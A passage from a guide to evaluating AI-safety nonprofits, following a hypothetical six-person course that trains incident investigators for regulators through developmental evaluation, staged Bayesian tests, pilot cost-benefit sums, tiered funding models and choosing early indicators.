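The evaluator then has a week or two to find out. She phones the four graduates of the first class whom regulators hired, and their managers. Suppose she learns that only one investigates incidents, while two write guidance for companies and one answers enquiries from the public. The managers explain that AI companies rarely hand over their records, so there is little to investigate.

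Four graduates may seem too few to learn from. But if 80% of the graduates whom regulators hire really went on to investigate incidents, the chance of finding at most one investigator among four would be

0.2⁴ + 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.027

or less than 3%. The organisation can therefore be fairly sure that its hopes were too high. It can't tell how much too high, because if the true share were half, the same result would turn up 31% of the time. The calculation also treats the four cases as independent. If all four graduates work for the same regulator, the calls reveal a good deal about that regulator and much less about the others.

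The whole team then meets for 90 minutes to interpret what the evaluator found. Gamble recommends asking "What?", "So what?" and "Now what?" in that order, so that the team discusses the evidence before anyone proposes a solution. Here, the evidence is that one graduate in four investigates incidents, and that the managers blame missing records. When the team asks what this means, a teacher might say that regulators will get better access to records soon, and the evaluator should ask how he knows. The founder might point out that the theory of change assumed an 80% chance that regulators would hire six graduates from the second class to investigate incidents. If the team lowers this to 50%, the chance that the whole chain holds falls from 1.5% to 0.9%.

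Someone has to decide by the end of the meeting what to do, even if the decision is to change nothing. The evaluator logs the decision the same day.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and decision-maker | 20 February; the founder, after the monthly meeting |
| Change | Two weeks on investigating with incomplete records replace two weeks on testing new models |
| Evidence | Calls to four graduates and their managers: one investigates incidents, and companies rarely hand over records |
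| Options rejected | Campaigning for a law on access to records (nobody on the team knows how); waiting for more evidence (the class starts in two weeks) |
| Expected result | In July, at least 10 graduates can reconstruct a staged incident with a third of the records missing |
| Review date | 31 July |

The entry for rejected options is easy to skip, but Gamble wants evaluators to record them, along with surprises and tensions, because people looking back on a project tend to remember a straight line from problem to solution. He also warns that a series of small decisions can set a new direction that nobody chose. For example, an AI company might offer to pay for two places on the course, and then for five. By the fourth class, half the students might be company staff with no intention of working for a regulator. Accepting each offer could look reasonable, and the log would let the team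 see the combined effect.

Twice a year, the team should revisit the theory of change. Gamble suggests rebuilding it from scratch and comparing it with the old version, since editing the old one tends to hide how much people's thinking has changed.

Gamble and colleagues use the term "DE-Lite" for a developmental evaluation with a smaller budget and less frequent work. Six people can manage only this version. The evaluator needs roughly 18 hours a month: ten for phone calls, short surveys and sitting in on classes, three for writing a one-page summary, two for keeping the log and following up on decisions, and three for meetings. Her colleagues need about eight hours a month in total. Adding two half-day reviews of the theory a year, which everyone attends, brings the total to 360 hours a year. If each of the six works 150 hours a month, this is a little over 3% of their time, or $30,000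 of a $900,000 budget.

### What happened at the US aid agency

USAID, then the US government's main foreign aid agency, tried developmental evaluation in four pilots between 2016 and 2021. A consortium of three organisations ran the pilots. Two managed the evaluations, and the third, the William Davidson Institute at the University of Michigan, studied how well they worked.

Three of the four pilots went ahead. In Cambodia, the evaluator worked with a network of nearly 60 organisations that wanted more children to grow up in safe families. Another pilot served several teams at USAID's innovation lab in Washington, and a later one helped staff carry out the agency's digital strategy. The remaining pilot, at USAID's Bureau for Food Security, did not go beyond the preparation stage.

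The DEPA-MERL Consortium's *Advancing the Use of Developmental Evaluation* (2020) reports the main findings, but it predates the results of the digital strategy pilot. The institute's researchers conducted more than 100 hours of interviews with 28 participants and three evaluators. They also collected 30 surveys, all from Cambodia and the innovation lab.

Between 72% and 76% of participants rated developmental evaluation better than traditional evaluation at taking account of local complexity, basing decisions on evidence, helping them adapt the programme, and giving timely feedback. Of the 26 people who said whether they wanted it to continue at their own organisation, 25 did, though seven of them wanted changes. Twenty-two of 26 would recommend it to others. The consortium's summary gives this figure as 96%, but that is the share who wanted to keep it themselves. In Cambodia, however, two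 thirds of respondents named the timing of feedback as the least valuable part. Esper and colleagues explain that USAID sometimes wanted to see the findings before the evaluator shared them, which slowed her down.

These answers are good evidence that participants found developmental evaluation useful, but weak evidence that it led the programmes to do more good. Nobody compared the programmes with similar ones that had no evaluator, so respondents were comparing their experience with other evaluations they remembered. The researchers didn't survey participants in the abandoned pilot, who would presumably have given lower marks. A capable colleague who attends meetings and helps with the work for more than a year is also likely to be popular, whether or not the programme helps more Cambodian children live in safe families.

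The researchers also found 39 changes that the evaluators had helped to bring about. In 25 of them, participants had used something that the evaluator had learned. The largest group, 14, were improvements to everyday operations, such as new procedures or clearer branding. But the count included documents that the evaluators had produced themselves, which are outputs rather than outcomes. It also relied heavily on the evaluators' own monthly logs and interviews. According to Esper and colleagues, the researchers checked a selection of the changes with other people and treated the rest as indirectly confirmed because the changes were connected.

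A decision in Cambodia is more persuasive. Social Impact, the company that led the consortium, reports that USAID used the evaluation's findings to restructure its awards and concentrate the work with one of two partners. A panellist at a USAID webinar said that this saved substantial resources, even after accounting for the cost of the evaluation. Social Impact sells evaluations, so it had a reason to choose a flattering example. But taking work away from a partner is expensive and unpopular, so a funder is unlikely to do it just to please an evaluator.

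It is unclear whether the pilots were worth their cost. In the survey, 52% said they didn't know how cost-effective their evaluation was, 28% thought it better value than traditional evaluation, and 10% thought it worse. Many respondents had little reason to know, since two of the four teams in the innovation lab pilot had paid nothing towards it. Of the 14 developmental evaluations that USAID conducted from 2010 to 2020, Social Impact counts four that cost more than $1 million, seven that cost between $500,000 and $1 million, and three that cost less than $500,000. Evaluations costing about $500,000 to $750,000 lasted from less than a year to more than three years, with teams of three to ten people.

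One of those would cost the six-person organisation more than half its annual budget. One of the cheapest of the 14 used a part-time evaluator for three years, which is closer to what the organisation could afford. But the evaluators in the first three pilots worked full time, so the favourable ratings may not carry over to someone with 18 hours a month. However, an operations manager already knows her team, whereas those evaluators had to spend months getting to know theirs.

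#### What helped and what got in the way

The DEPA-MERL Consortium counted how often people mentioned different influences on the pilots. The evaluator's skills were the most common helpful influence, at 17% of helpful mentions, followed by the way she collected and shared data. Programme leadership was the most common obstacle, at 15%, followed closely by USAID's culture and procedures. However, more than half of the interviews were with the evaluators themselves, who may have noticed other people's failings more readily than their own. Every influence also appeared as both a help and an obstacle. For example, leaders helped a great deal when they made time for the findings, but could halt the work if they were always too busy.

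Baylor, Fatehi and Esper (2019), in *Key Lessons from an Attempted Developmental Evaluation Pilot*, describe a pilot at USAID's Bureau for Food Security. It began in December 2018, just before a 35-day government shutdown and while USAID was reorganising the whole bureau. For the first four and a half months, the evaluator had no access to the building and worked in a café, where it was hard to ask sensitive questions. Nobody had decided which team she should join. Decision-makers kept leaving, and the bureau and the consortium never agreed on what she should evaluate. Some staff treated her as extra help for odd jobs.

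When the researchers discussed the pilot with Patton, he told them that people in the bureau's situation need help organising themselves and have no use for someone who tells them what is going on. Developmental evaluation may therefore not help them, even though it is supposed to suit uncertain times. The same would apply to a small organisation whose co-founder has just left and whose staff don't know who is in charge. It should settle that before starting a developmental evaluation. Esper and colleagues also advise ending a developmental evaluation early if the participants lose interest, to save time and money.

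### Can an insider judge the work?

In February the operations manager helped persuade her colleagues to teach two weeks on incomplete records, and in July she has to tell them whether it worked. If it didn't, she will be criticising her own advice, and if the whole course looks weak, she could lose her job for reporting that honestly.

Patton writes that a developmental evaluator supports the team's values and vision, and that her credibility depends on mutual respect, whereas a traditional evaluator's depends on independence. Gamble goes further and advises teams to ask whether a prospective evaluator shares the values behind their work, since trust will erode if she doesn't. Choosing an evaluator this way makes meetings smoother, but it tends to exclude the people most likely to raise a fundamental objection. Everyone in the six-person organisation has staked a career on the belief that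 everyday incidents reveal something about how a catastrophe would start. An evaluator who shares that belief will ask how to investigate incidents better, but may never question whether they are worth investigating.

Even evaluators with an outside employer came under pressure at USAID. The DEPA-MERL Consortium reports that, more than once, a few participants responded to findings that called for a change by trying to discredit the evaluator. A staff member evaluating her own team of six would have less protection and would probably learn to soften her findings.

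A team can also use developmental evaluation to put off judgement indefinitely. When Patton asked the director in Minnesota when he wanted a summative evaluation, the director said "never", if it meant standardising the programme. Gamble responds to the charge that developmental evaluation avoids accountability by saying that the evaluation has failed if nothing gets developed. This is a low standard, because an organisation could redesign its course every year for a decade, learn something each time, and still have no effect on how regulators investigate AI incidents.

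One remedy is an outside reviewer who reads the log and the evaluator's notes twice a year. The William Davidson Institute did something similar at USAID, interviewing the evaluators every month and checking some of their claims with other people. But it belonged to the same consortium as the companies whose work it was studying, and such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. A reviewer who knows enough about AI safety to be useful may be a friend of the founder or depend on the same funder. A former accident investigator from outside the field might be a better choice. The reviewer should also phone a few graduates and managers, picking them without consulting the team, because the log contains only what the evaluator chose to write down.

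Dating decisions also makes it harder for a team to redefine its aims later. If the entry for 20 February sets a target of 10 graduates by 31 July, the team can't claim in August that it was trying to raise morale. But the team can still choose easy targets, or respond to every disappointment with another change and a new date. To prevent that, the organisation needs stage tests, each with a passing mark and a decision about what to do if it fails.

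The strongest remedy is to set a date by which the organisation must settle on a programme model. Suppose that 60% of graduates pass the staged incident. With one class of 20, the margin of error on the pass rate is about 21 percentage points either way, so a much better or worse course could easily have produced the same result. With three classes of that size, the margin shrinks to about 12 points, but the organisation can combine the classes only if it taught them much the same course. If it changes the course each time, it has only 20 people on which to judge each version.

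The Minnesota staff would object that conditions change during the evaluation, and for AI they would have a point. Three annual classes take three years, and by the end engineers taught from a fixed syllabus would be learning to investigate systems that nobody uses any more. The organisation can partly solve this by updating the material while keeping the admission standard and the difficulty of the final exercise the same. The incident in the exercise will need new details each year, so the regulators' own investigators should confirm that it is about as hard as the last one. The organisation could then compare one class with the next, though a rise in the pass rate wouldn't show which of the changes had caused it.

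A funder could also judge how well the team adapts, much as the board in Minnesota did. If nine of the last twelve changes in the log had the result the team expected, the team probably understands its own programme. If only three did, it may be guessing. This is useful evidence about the team's judgement, but a team can predict exam results well while its graduates change nothing at work.

The date should be one the team can't quietly move, such as the end of a grant. Saltwater Network, one of the organisations in Gamble's primer, used developmental evaluation while its programmes were evolving, then switched to a more summative review of three years of work at the end of a major funding cycle. The six-person organisation could promise that by the end of its next grant it will have a course it is willing to teach twice without major changes. If it doesn't, it should say so when it applies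 for more money, and the funder can decide whether to pay for another year of exploring.

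## Testing a theory of change in stages

A *stage test* checks one link in a theory of change against a passing mark the organisation set before it had the data. In early March, the six-person organisation has five links it could test, very little money to test them, and a second class that has just started. The order of the tests matters because a failed test is most useful before the organisation has spent its money.

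### Which link to test first

The organisation would do better to start with the links in its theory of change that are most doubtful, easiest to check and most likely to change what it does next, rather than test them in chronological order. If it first checks whether students finish, then whether they can investigate, and only then whether regulators hire them, it might not discover until its third year that regulators had no vacancies.

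Doubt and cost combine into a simple rule. Suppose that the organisation has two tests in mind, and that failing either would make it stop. Asking ten regulators about vacancies takes 40 hours of staff time, or about $3,300, and has a 45% chance of a failing result. Rehearsing the final exercise with outside investigators costs $25,000 and has a 35% chance of a failing result. If c is the cost of a test and f is the chance of failing it, running test 1 before test 2 costs on average

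c₁ + (1 − f₁) × c₂

because the organisation pays for test 2 only if it passes test 1. This is cheaper than the reverse order whenever c₁/f₁ is smaller than c₂/f₂. The ratio is about $7,300 for asking regulators and $71,000 for the rehearsal. Asking regulators first brings the average bill to about $17,000, against $27,000 for rehearsing first.

The rule assumes that a failed test would change the organisation's plans, but some results come too late to do that. A rule change that takes four years can't affect this year's budget, however doubtful that link is.

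The most doubtful link is the last one, that the changes graduates bring about will lower severe risk. The organisation gave it a 20% chance of holding. Nobody can test it fully, but someone could spend two days reading about 50 incidents that regulators handled last year and count how many involved a failure that might cause severe harm on a larger scale. If only two did, the organisation would have a reason to look for different regulators before teaching anyone else. VoxDev's *Ideas getting bigger and better* similarly advises programmes that are about to expand to find and explore whatever most threatens the idea at scale.

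### How far a result should move an estimate

In February, after phoning its first graduates, the organisation lowered its estimate of the chance that regulators would hire six of the second class to investigate incidents. The estimate fell from 80% to 50%. The organisation now asks ten regulators to name a funded vacancy on an investigation team and to agree in writing to interview graduates for it. It requires written agreement because an official who says on the phone that she would love to hire someone hasn't committed to anything. The test is passed if at least four of the ten regulators do both.

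Suppose that the organisation would pass this test 80% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

A 50% chance is odds of 1. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, which raises the probability to 2.67/3.67, or 73%. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, which lowers the probability to 22%.

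The 80% and 30% are guesses, though the organisation can build them from simpler ones. If each regulator has a 48% chance of agreeing when the claim is true and a 28% chance when it is false, and they decide independently, then at least four of the ten will agree 79% and 30% of the time. The exercise is useful because it makes the organisation ask how often it would pass the test if the claim were false. Suppose it surveyed students instead, and 95% of good courses and 90% of useless ones get high satisfaction scores. A high score would raise a 50% estimate that the course is good to only 51%.

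How strict the mark should be depends on the decision. With a mark of six regulators, a pass would raise the estimate to 91%, but the organisation would pass only 18% of the time, and a failure would lower the estimate only to 41%. A mark of four is better for deciding whether to stop. A mark of six might suit a decision that needs more certainty, such as whether to double the size of the course.

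The organisation should also report the number of agreements, since a pass or a failure alone doesn't show how close the result was. The 73% estimate is an average over every passing result, from four agreements to ten. Exactly four would justify an estimate of 55%, and exactly three would justify 34%.

### Putting the tests in writing

For each test, the organisation should write down the passing mark, the sample, the date and what it will do if the result falls short. Thomas-Walters (*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, 2026) audited 17 programmes and found none that had specified its outcome measures before a class began. The training organisation ML4Good replied that it had fixed its measures before surveying its alumni, though not before their courses ran. That is much better than choosing measures after the survey, but staff who have watched a class for months already have a fair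 idea of which measures will show good results.

These are possible tests for the first three links. The hiring link takes up two rows because it contains two claims.

| Claim | Test and sample | Date and passing mark | If the organisation fails | Estimate before | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 students finish | Attendance of the whole class | 6 April: at most two have left | Phone everyone who left, and fix the commonest complaint within two weeks | 90% | 96% | 43% |
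| 12 graduates meet the regulators' standard | A shorter staged incident for the whole class, with two outside investigators as judges | 15 May: at least nine pass | Practice cases replace the last month of lectures | 70% | 86% | 40% |
| Regulators hire six graduates to investigate | Written requests to ten regulators | 31 March: four offer interviews for a funded vacancy | Recruit no third class until four do, and help this class find other safety jobs | 50% | 73% | 22% |
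| Regulators had nobody as good | Calls to hiring managers at the same ten regulators about their last runner-up | 31 March: six say the runner-up could not have done the job | Place graduates only with regulators that are short of candidates | 50% | 64% | 33% |

In the table, the rehearsal has the same assumed pass rates as the vacancy test, 80% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. The rates for attendance are 95% and 40%. The runner-up calls are a weaker test, with rates of 70% and 40%, because a manager may not remember the runner-up or may want to flatter the person she hired.

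The entry for vacancies is a *stopping rule*, a condition that ends a piece of work unless someone can show it was not met. The rule works only if someone other than the founder declares the result. The organisation's outside reviewer could do this, and the funder could hold a copy of the table. The organisation may still override the rule when something unforeseen happens, such as a new law that creates 50 vacancies in April, but it should write down its reason the same day.

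If the organisation passes all four tests, the probability of the hiring link rises from 25% to 46%, assuming the link's two claims are independent. The probability that the whole chain holds rises from 0.9% to 2.3%. Even if the first three links were certain, it would be only 6%, because the probabilities of the last two are 30% and 20%.

### What a pilot is worth

Testing costs money that could have gone on the work itself. Suppose the organisation is considering a new course, this time for regulators' lawyers. It would cost $900,000. A funder would value the result at $3 million if the course works and at nothing if it doesn't. The organisation thinks the course has a 30% chance of working, so the expected gain is 0.3 × $3 million − $900,000, which is zero.

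A $100,000 pilot would have an 80% chance of giving the correct result, whether or not the course works. The probability that the course works and passes is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability that it doesn't work but still passes is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

| Result of the pilot | Chance of this result | Chance that the course works | Expected gain from running the full course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 38% | 63% | $995,000 |
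| Failure | 62% | 10% | −$610,000 |

If the pilot fails, the organisation drops the course and loses only the cost of the pilot. The expected gain from testing first is therefore 0.38 × $995,000 − $100,000, or about $278,000.

The gain comes from cancelling bad courses. There is a 56% chance that the pilot stops a course that would have wasted $900,000, and a 6% chance that it stops one that would have produced a net $2.1 million. If the organisation would go ahead even after a failed pilot, because it had already hired the teachers, the pilot would waste $100,000.

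### When there may not be time

Many people in AI safety would object that a pilot takes months they can't spare. Ryan Kidd of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, argued in the discussion under Thomas-Walters's audit against admitting one class by lottery to measure the programme's effect. "We are racing against time," he wrote, citing a median estimate of only a few years until artificial general intelligence. Admitting weaker fellows could waste the time of the best mentors, who volunteer and choose whom they work with. The most important results, such as new research organisations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

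The lawyers' course shows how much delay a pilot can justify. If waiting for the result destroys a fraction d of the course's value, the expected gain from testing first is

0.24 × $3 million × (1 − d) − 0.38 × $900,000 − $100,000

which reaches zero when d is 0.386. The pilot still pays unless the delay destroys more than about 39% of the value.

To put this in months, suppose the course would produce value evenly until some date after which it no longer matters, perhaps because AI systems do the investigating. If that date is two years away, a six-month pilot loses a quarter of the value and is still worth running. The pilot is not worth running if the date is less than about 16 months away.

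The organisation could also start the full course at once and test it during the first three months. This avoids the delay of a separate pilot, but the organisation will have spent $225,000 by the time it learns that the course has failed. If the test is as accurate as the pilot and costs the same, the expected gain is about $139,000, which is more than the pilot's if the delay would destroy more than 19% of the course's value. This works only if the organisation can stop paying for the rest of the year after a failed test, so it needs short contracts and a lease it can leave.

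The answer is sensitive to the starting assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Assumption | Launch at once | Pilot first | Loss from delay at which launching becomes as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $0 | $278,000 | 39% |
| The pilot is right only 60% of the time | $0 | $26,000 | 5% |
| The course has a 50% chance of working | $600,000 | $650,000 | 4% |
| The course has a 60% chance of working | $900,000 | $836,000 | Launching is better even without delay |
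| The course is worth $10 million if it works | $2.1 million | $2 million | Launching is better even without delay |

The last row is the most important for AI safety, because founders who hope to prevent a catastrophe tend to put a very high value on success. If a successful course would be worth $10 million, running it has an expected value of $968,000 even after a failed pilot. That is more than the course costs, so the organisation would run it whatever the pilot showed.

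However, the money could also go to other projects, and a founder who says her work is too valuable to test is usually assuming that none of them is as valuable. If funders have other ways to turn $900,000 into an expected $3 million, the course has to beat $3 million, so one with an expected value of $968,000 should stop. Every figure in the original calculation is then a bit over three times larger, and the pilot is again worth running unless the delay destroys more than 39% of the value.

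Thomas-Walters replied to Kidd that a wartime mentality was an argument for studying past applicants, because this would not make any class worse or require mentors to accept anyone they hadn't chosen. She is right that a test using existing records doesn't delay the work. Asking regulators about vacancies while the class is running wouldn't delay it either. The objection applies mainly to tests that delay the work or change who takes part in it.

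### Funds that pay in tiers

Some funders apply the same reasoning to a whole portfolio by making small grants to untested ideas and larger ones as the evidence improves. One of the best known is Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), which began in 2010 inside USAID. After USAID was dissolved, DIV's former leaders relaunched it as an independent charity with $48 million, according to DIV Fund's *New $48M Fund Launches to Advance Cost-Effective Global Development Solutions* (2026). Coefficient Giving is one of its donors.

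The DIV Fund's request for proposals sets out three tiers. The rules below apply to projects that expect long-term funding from governments or donors. Businesses can instead show that customers will pay.

| Tier | Usual limit | Evidence needed to apply | What the grant should find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | $200,000 | A theory of change and a plan to test its main assumptions, but no causal evidence | Whether the idea works in practice and people will use it |
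| Test | $500,000 | A successful pilot | Whether it improves lives compared with a credible counterfactual, usually through a randomised trial |
| Scale | $1.5 million | Causal evidence and a case that it is cost-effective | Whether it can keep running at scale without the fund |

DIV Fund's *What We Fund* adds that applicants can enter at any tier and that payments depend on agreed milestones. Winning one grant doesn't improve the chances of getting the next. This matters because a funder that has already backed a project has an interest in seeing it as a success.

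Michael Kremer, the Nobel laureate who co-founded DIV, and three colleagues have estimated its returns using a method explained in the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*. DIV backed 41 innovations between 2010 and 2012. Nine reached more than a million people, and five of those nine had good data on their effects. The researchers compared the total benefits of those five alone with the cost of the whole portfolio. Kremer's *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics* (2023) puts the benefits through 2019 at $281 million and the cost at $16 million, a ratio of at least 17 to 1. The DIV Fund now advertises 39 to 1, which it calls an updated estimate, but it links to an analysis of an earlier subset. Global Innovation Fund's *GIF Social Rate of Return* uses the same approach for a similar fund and gets at least 5 to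 1, based on five of 38 innovations.

One of DIV's five successes was cheap reading glasses, for which it provided $430,000, or 5% of the investment in developing them. A trial found that tea pickers with glasses were 22% more productive. The researchers assumed half that gain for the 6.8 million pairs distributed and credited DIV with 5% of the benefit, which came to $31.8 million. This avoids counting the same benefit twice, but as Kremer acknowledges, it doesn't measure what would have happened without DIV's money. DIV's impact was close to zero if another donor would have replaced the $430,000, and may have been much more than 5% of the benefit if nobody would have. The ratio is a lower bound only if you accept this way of sharing credit. Kremer also discloses that he is DIV's scientific director and helped to develop some of the innovations.

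The estimate is decent evidence that funding many cheap experiments can be worthwhile even when most of them fail, but much weaker evidence that dividing grants into tiers helps. The 41 innovations received 43 grants, and only two got both a pilot grant and a test grant in that period. Pilots and tests also each reached roughly eight people per dollar. A fund that had made the same small grants without tiers might have done just as well.

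AI safety funders could still adopt much of the model. They could make a small first grant to test the least certain assumptions, ask for stronger evidence before a larger one, and judge the portfolio as a whole. *Enabling Stage Based Learning* (2024), by the research group Innovations for Poverty Action, similarly divides a programme into five stages (ideate, refine, prove, adapt and scale), each with its own focus for learning. Funders could reasonably excuse an organisation from proving that its course works while it is still refining it.

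DIV's measure of success transfers less well to AI safety. DIV accepts an intermediate outcome such as vaccination because earlier research has shown that vaccination improves health, but no comparable research connects trained investigators with a lower risk of catastrophe. DIV's pilots also usually involve hundreds or thousands of people, while the six-person organisation has 20 students. The fund typically turns down accelerators, boot camps and other intermediaries whose effects are indirect, and it would probably count the six-person organisation among them. An AI safety fund could require counterfactual evidence for the early links in a theory of change, where there are people to compare, but would have to judge the later links by argument.

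Tiers can also fail if the first grant is too small. Coordinal Research, a start-up that tried to automate AI safety research, raised $125,000 in 2025. After winding it down in 2026, its founder wrote that grants too small for the work may do more harm than good, because they keep people trying without enough money to succeed. He would have preferred 6 to 12 months without thinking about fundraising. A pilot grant should at least cover the test that determines whether there will be another grant, and the months spent waiting for the funder's decision.

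### Stopping on the evidence

Organisations rarely close because of their own test results. The clearest example of a change of course in AI safety comes from a funder, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its Safeguarded AI programme planned to fund, in stages, AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered £1 million in total to up to five teams, which had three and a half months to write full proposals, and then £18 million to a single winner.

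ARIA cancelled the £18 million award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explains that the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected. He had planned to pay a team to develop abilities that he now thought ordinary models would soon have, and he expected he would probably choose no winner. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, the money went to another part of the programme, which builds tools for checking software and other systems mathematically.

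The assumption that failed was that the change would not have happened anyway. ARIA had good reasons to abandon the selection, but it had no stopping rule. Dalrymple says it hadn't occurred to him that he could stop so close to the deadline until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" A rule written at the start, such as "we will not open the second phase if general models can already do half of these tasks", might have spared the teams a summer of writing proposals.

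Coordinal is a more mixed case, though its founder had some evidence of his own. In February 2026 a friend who tried the product couldn't work out how to use it, and AI companies had already released tools that did much of what he had built. He decided to stop unless someone funded him, and Coefficient Giving then turned down his $1 million budget. He was also burned out and had parted from two co-founders in four months. He regrets not setting sharper milestones and not showing people his work earlier. He could have shown the product to a friend many months before, and doing so took far less time than building it.

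Other organisations close because they run out of money, which is not evidence that their work failed. Arkose, which arranged one-to-one calls to interest experienced machine learning researchers in AI safety, closed for this reason in 2025. It had spoken to 311 people. Only 52% gave feedback, and 78% of those said that the first call had accelerated their involvement, which is about 41% of everyone it called. This doesn't show that funders were wrong not to give Arkose more money, especially as most people answered straight after the call.

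### How Kairos revised an estimate

Kairos, which trains early-career people in AI safety and supports university groups, has publicly revised its estimate of how long its most promising participants take to have an impact, one of the main assumptions behind its work. When it started in 2024, it estimated one to three years. Its staff worried that powerful AI might arrive first and considered a major change of direction. In 2026, in the post announcing a $50 million grant, Kairos lowered the estimate to five to nine months and said it would therefore do more for early-career people.

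Kairos usefully published the old estimate, the new one and the decision that followed, but the evidence for the new estimate is thin. Kairos mentions several lines of evidence, but the only one it describes is that staff noticed a large number of promising people "converting unusually fast" among roughly the top 10% of people in SPAR, its research programme, and the top 30% in Pathfinder, its programme for university group organisers. It gives no count and doesn't define impact. Its examples of the new urgency include people leaving university or well-paid jobs to retrain, which can happen quickly without affecting AI risk for years.

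Selection could have produced much of the change. People who move quickly show up in the records first, and a fast-growing programme has mostly recent participants. Suppose a programme ran four classes, 24, 18, 12 and 6 months ago, with 15, 30, 60 and 120 promising people. In every class, a third take 6 months to find a safety job, a third take 18 and a third take 30, so the true average is 18 months for each class. If staff counted only those who had found a job so far, they would find 75 people who took 6 months, 15 who took 18 and nobody who took 30. The average would be 8 months, which is inside Kairos's new range.

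Ratings that staff made when participants applied are a fair way to choose the most promising people. Later ratings could add to the problem, since staff may have considered someone promising partly because she had already found a job.

The estimate could still be right. Kairos's explanation, that people feel more urgency, is plausible, and its staff know far more about their participants than they published. They could check by comparing one class from 2024 with one from 2025. For each class, they would take everyone they rated as promising on admission, including people who still hadn't found a job, and calculate the share who had started full-time safety work within nine months. If that share rose from 10% to 40%, for example, the rise couldn't be explained by records that leave out people who take longer to find work.

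### How stage tests go wrong

A team that misses a target will be tempted to lower it. If the target was four regulators agreeing to interview graduates and only three agree, someone will probably argue that three is close enough and that another regulator sounded interested. Repeating a test until it produces a pass has the same effect and is harder to notice. If a false claim has a 30% chance of passing the vacancy test on each attempt, it has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. If the organisation reports only that it passed, a funder who knows about the three attempts should raise their estimate that the claim is true from 50% to 60%, whereas a pass on a single attempt would have justified 73%. The organisation should therefore report every attempt, including any it considers a false start.

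Teams also tend to test the links they already feel sure of. Attendance, satisfaction and exam scores are easy to collect and usually favourable. The six-person organisation could pass its attendance test every year and learn almost nothing, since a pass only raises the estimate from 90% to 96%. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the list of tests with the probabilities in the theory of change. If the organisation has tested every link above 70% and none below 40%, it has been avoiding the tests it is most likely to fail.

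Success in the early links can make the later ones look safer than they are. *How RCTs inform scaling decisions* (Chomitz, 2024) describes No Lean Season, a programme that gave poor rural farm workers a small travel subsidy to find work elsewhere during the hungry months. It did well in small trials, but in a larger one the subsidies went mainly to people who would have travelled anyway, and the programme stopped. Faulty delivery may have been to blame, and small trials can miss that too. The same could happen to the six-person organisation. Its first 20 students might be engineers who would never have considered working for a regulator, while a course for 200 might attract mainly people who were already applying to regulators. If the organisation grows, it will have to test its hiring link again.

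## Choosing early indicators of progress

The six-person organisation can find out in July whether its graduates are able to investigate an incident. It will need about four years to learn whether their investigations change any rules, and by then it will have spent $3.6 million. In the meantime, it has to rely on *early indicators*, measures it can take now and believes will predict a later outcome.

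### What makes an indicator trustworthy

A good indicator changes before the outcome does, early enough to affect a decision, and both change for the same reason. Students' scores on a staged incident rise as they learn to investigate, and the same skill will help them with real cases. Applications, by contrast, might rise because a newspaper mentioned the course. The indicator should also distinguish good work from bad, which satisfaction scores usually fail to do. The organisation can check this with a small trial in which two experienced investigators and two untrained engineers work through the staged incident. If all four get similar scores, the exercise isn't measuring investigative skill.

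Lastly, an indicator should be hard to raise without doing the work. This is easy to overlook because an indicator can predict the outcome well until somebody sets a target for it. Suppose the organisation has 400 hours a year to help graduates find jobs with regulators. An investigation post takes 50 hours because such posts are few and the hiring process is long. Any other post takes 20 hours. At first the staff spend most of their time on investigation posts. Then a funder asks for the number of placements, and the staff switch most of their time to the other posts, which raise the count faster.

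| | Hours on investigation posts | Hours on other posts | Investigators placed | Others placed | Total placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target | 300 | 100 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| After the target | 100 | 300 | 2 | 15 | 17 |

Placements rise by 55% while the number of investigators falls by two thirds. The figure of 17 placements is accurate and would look excellent in a grant report. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law. Once people have a reason to raise a measure, it tends to stop reflecting what it used to measure. The simplest protection is to report a second figure that would fall if someone raised the first by taking shortcuts, in this case the number of investigators.

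### Indicators for different kinds of work

| Work | Usable indicator | What it misses | Misleading indicator | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Another team gets the same result, or an AI company uses the method before releasing a model | Whether the result bears on catastrophic risk | Number of papers | Whether anything in them is true or new |
| Training | Gain on a staged incident, with outside markers who don't know which attempt came first | Whether graduates get jobs that use the skill | Student satisfaction | Whether anyone learned anything |
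| Technical standards | Two auditors apply the draft to the same AI system and reach the same verdict, and a company fixes something to comply | Whether the standard covers the most dangerous failures | Number of companies that endorse it | Whether complying would make them change anything |
| Communications | Share of a random sample of the audience who can explain the argument a month later | Whether the argument is right, and whether anyone acts on it | Number of views | Whether viewers understood or believed it |

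View counts and similar indicators can mislead when they are high, since a million views don't show that a video influenced anyone. They are still informative when they are very low, because a video with 40 views has influenced almost nobody. Policy work needs its own targets, because a law usually has many campaigners behind it and it is hard to tell how much any one of them contributed. A training programme also has to compare its graduates with similar people who never took the course.

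### Judging research before anyone agrees on its worth

Research is the hardest of these to judge, because experts can disagree for years about whether a result matters. Suppose the six-person organisation publishes a method for working out why an AI system failed, even when half the records are missing.

A new organisation could ask experts to review one of its papers without knowing who wrote it. It might mix the paper with three by other groups on similar topics, remove the names, and ask three reviewers to rank the four. If the reviewers ranked at random, all three would put the organisation's paper first only one time in 64. If they spent five hours on each paper and charged $100 an hour, the review would cost $6,000. Some reviewers will recognise the work because the field is so small, so it helps to recruit at least one from a neighbouring field such as software security. Reviewers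 should also rate the quality of the work separately from whether it would reduce risk from AI if it succeeded, because an excellent paper can address an unimportant problem.

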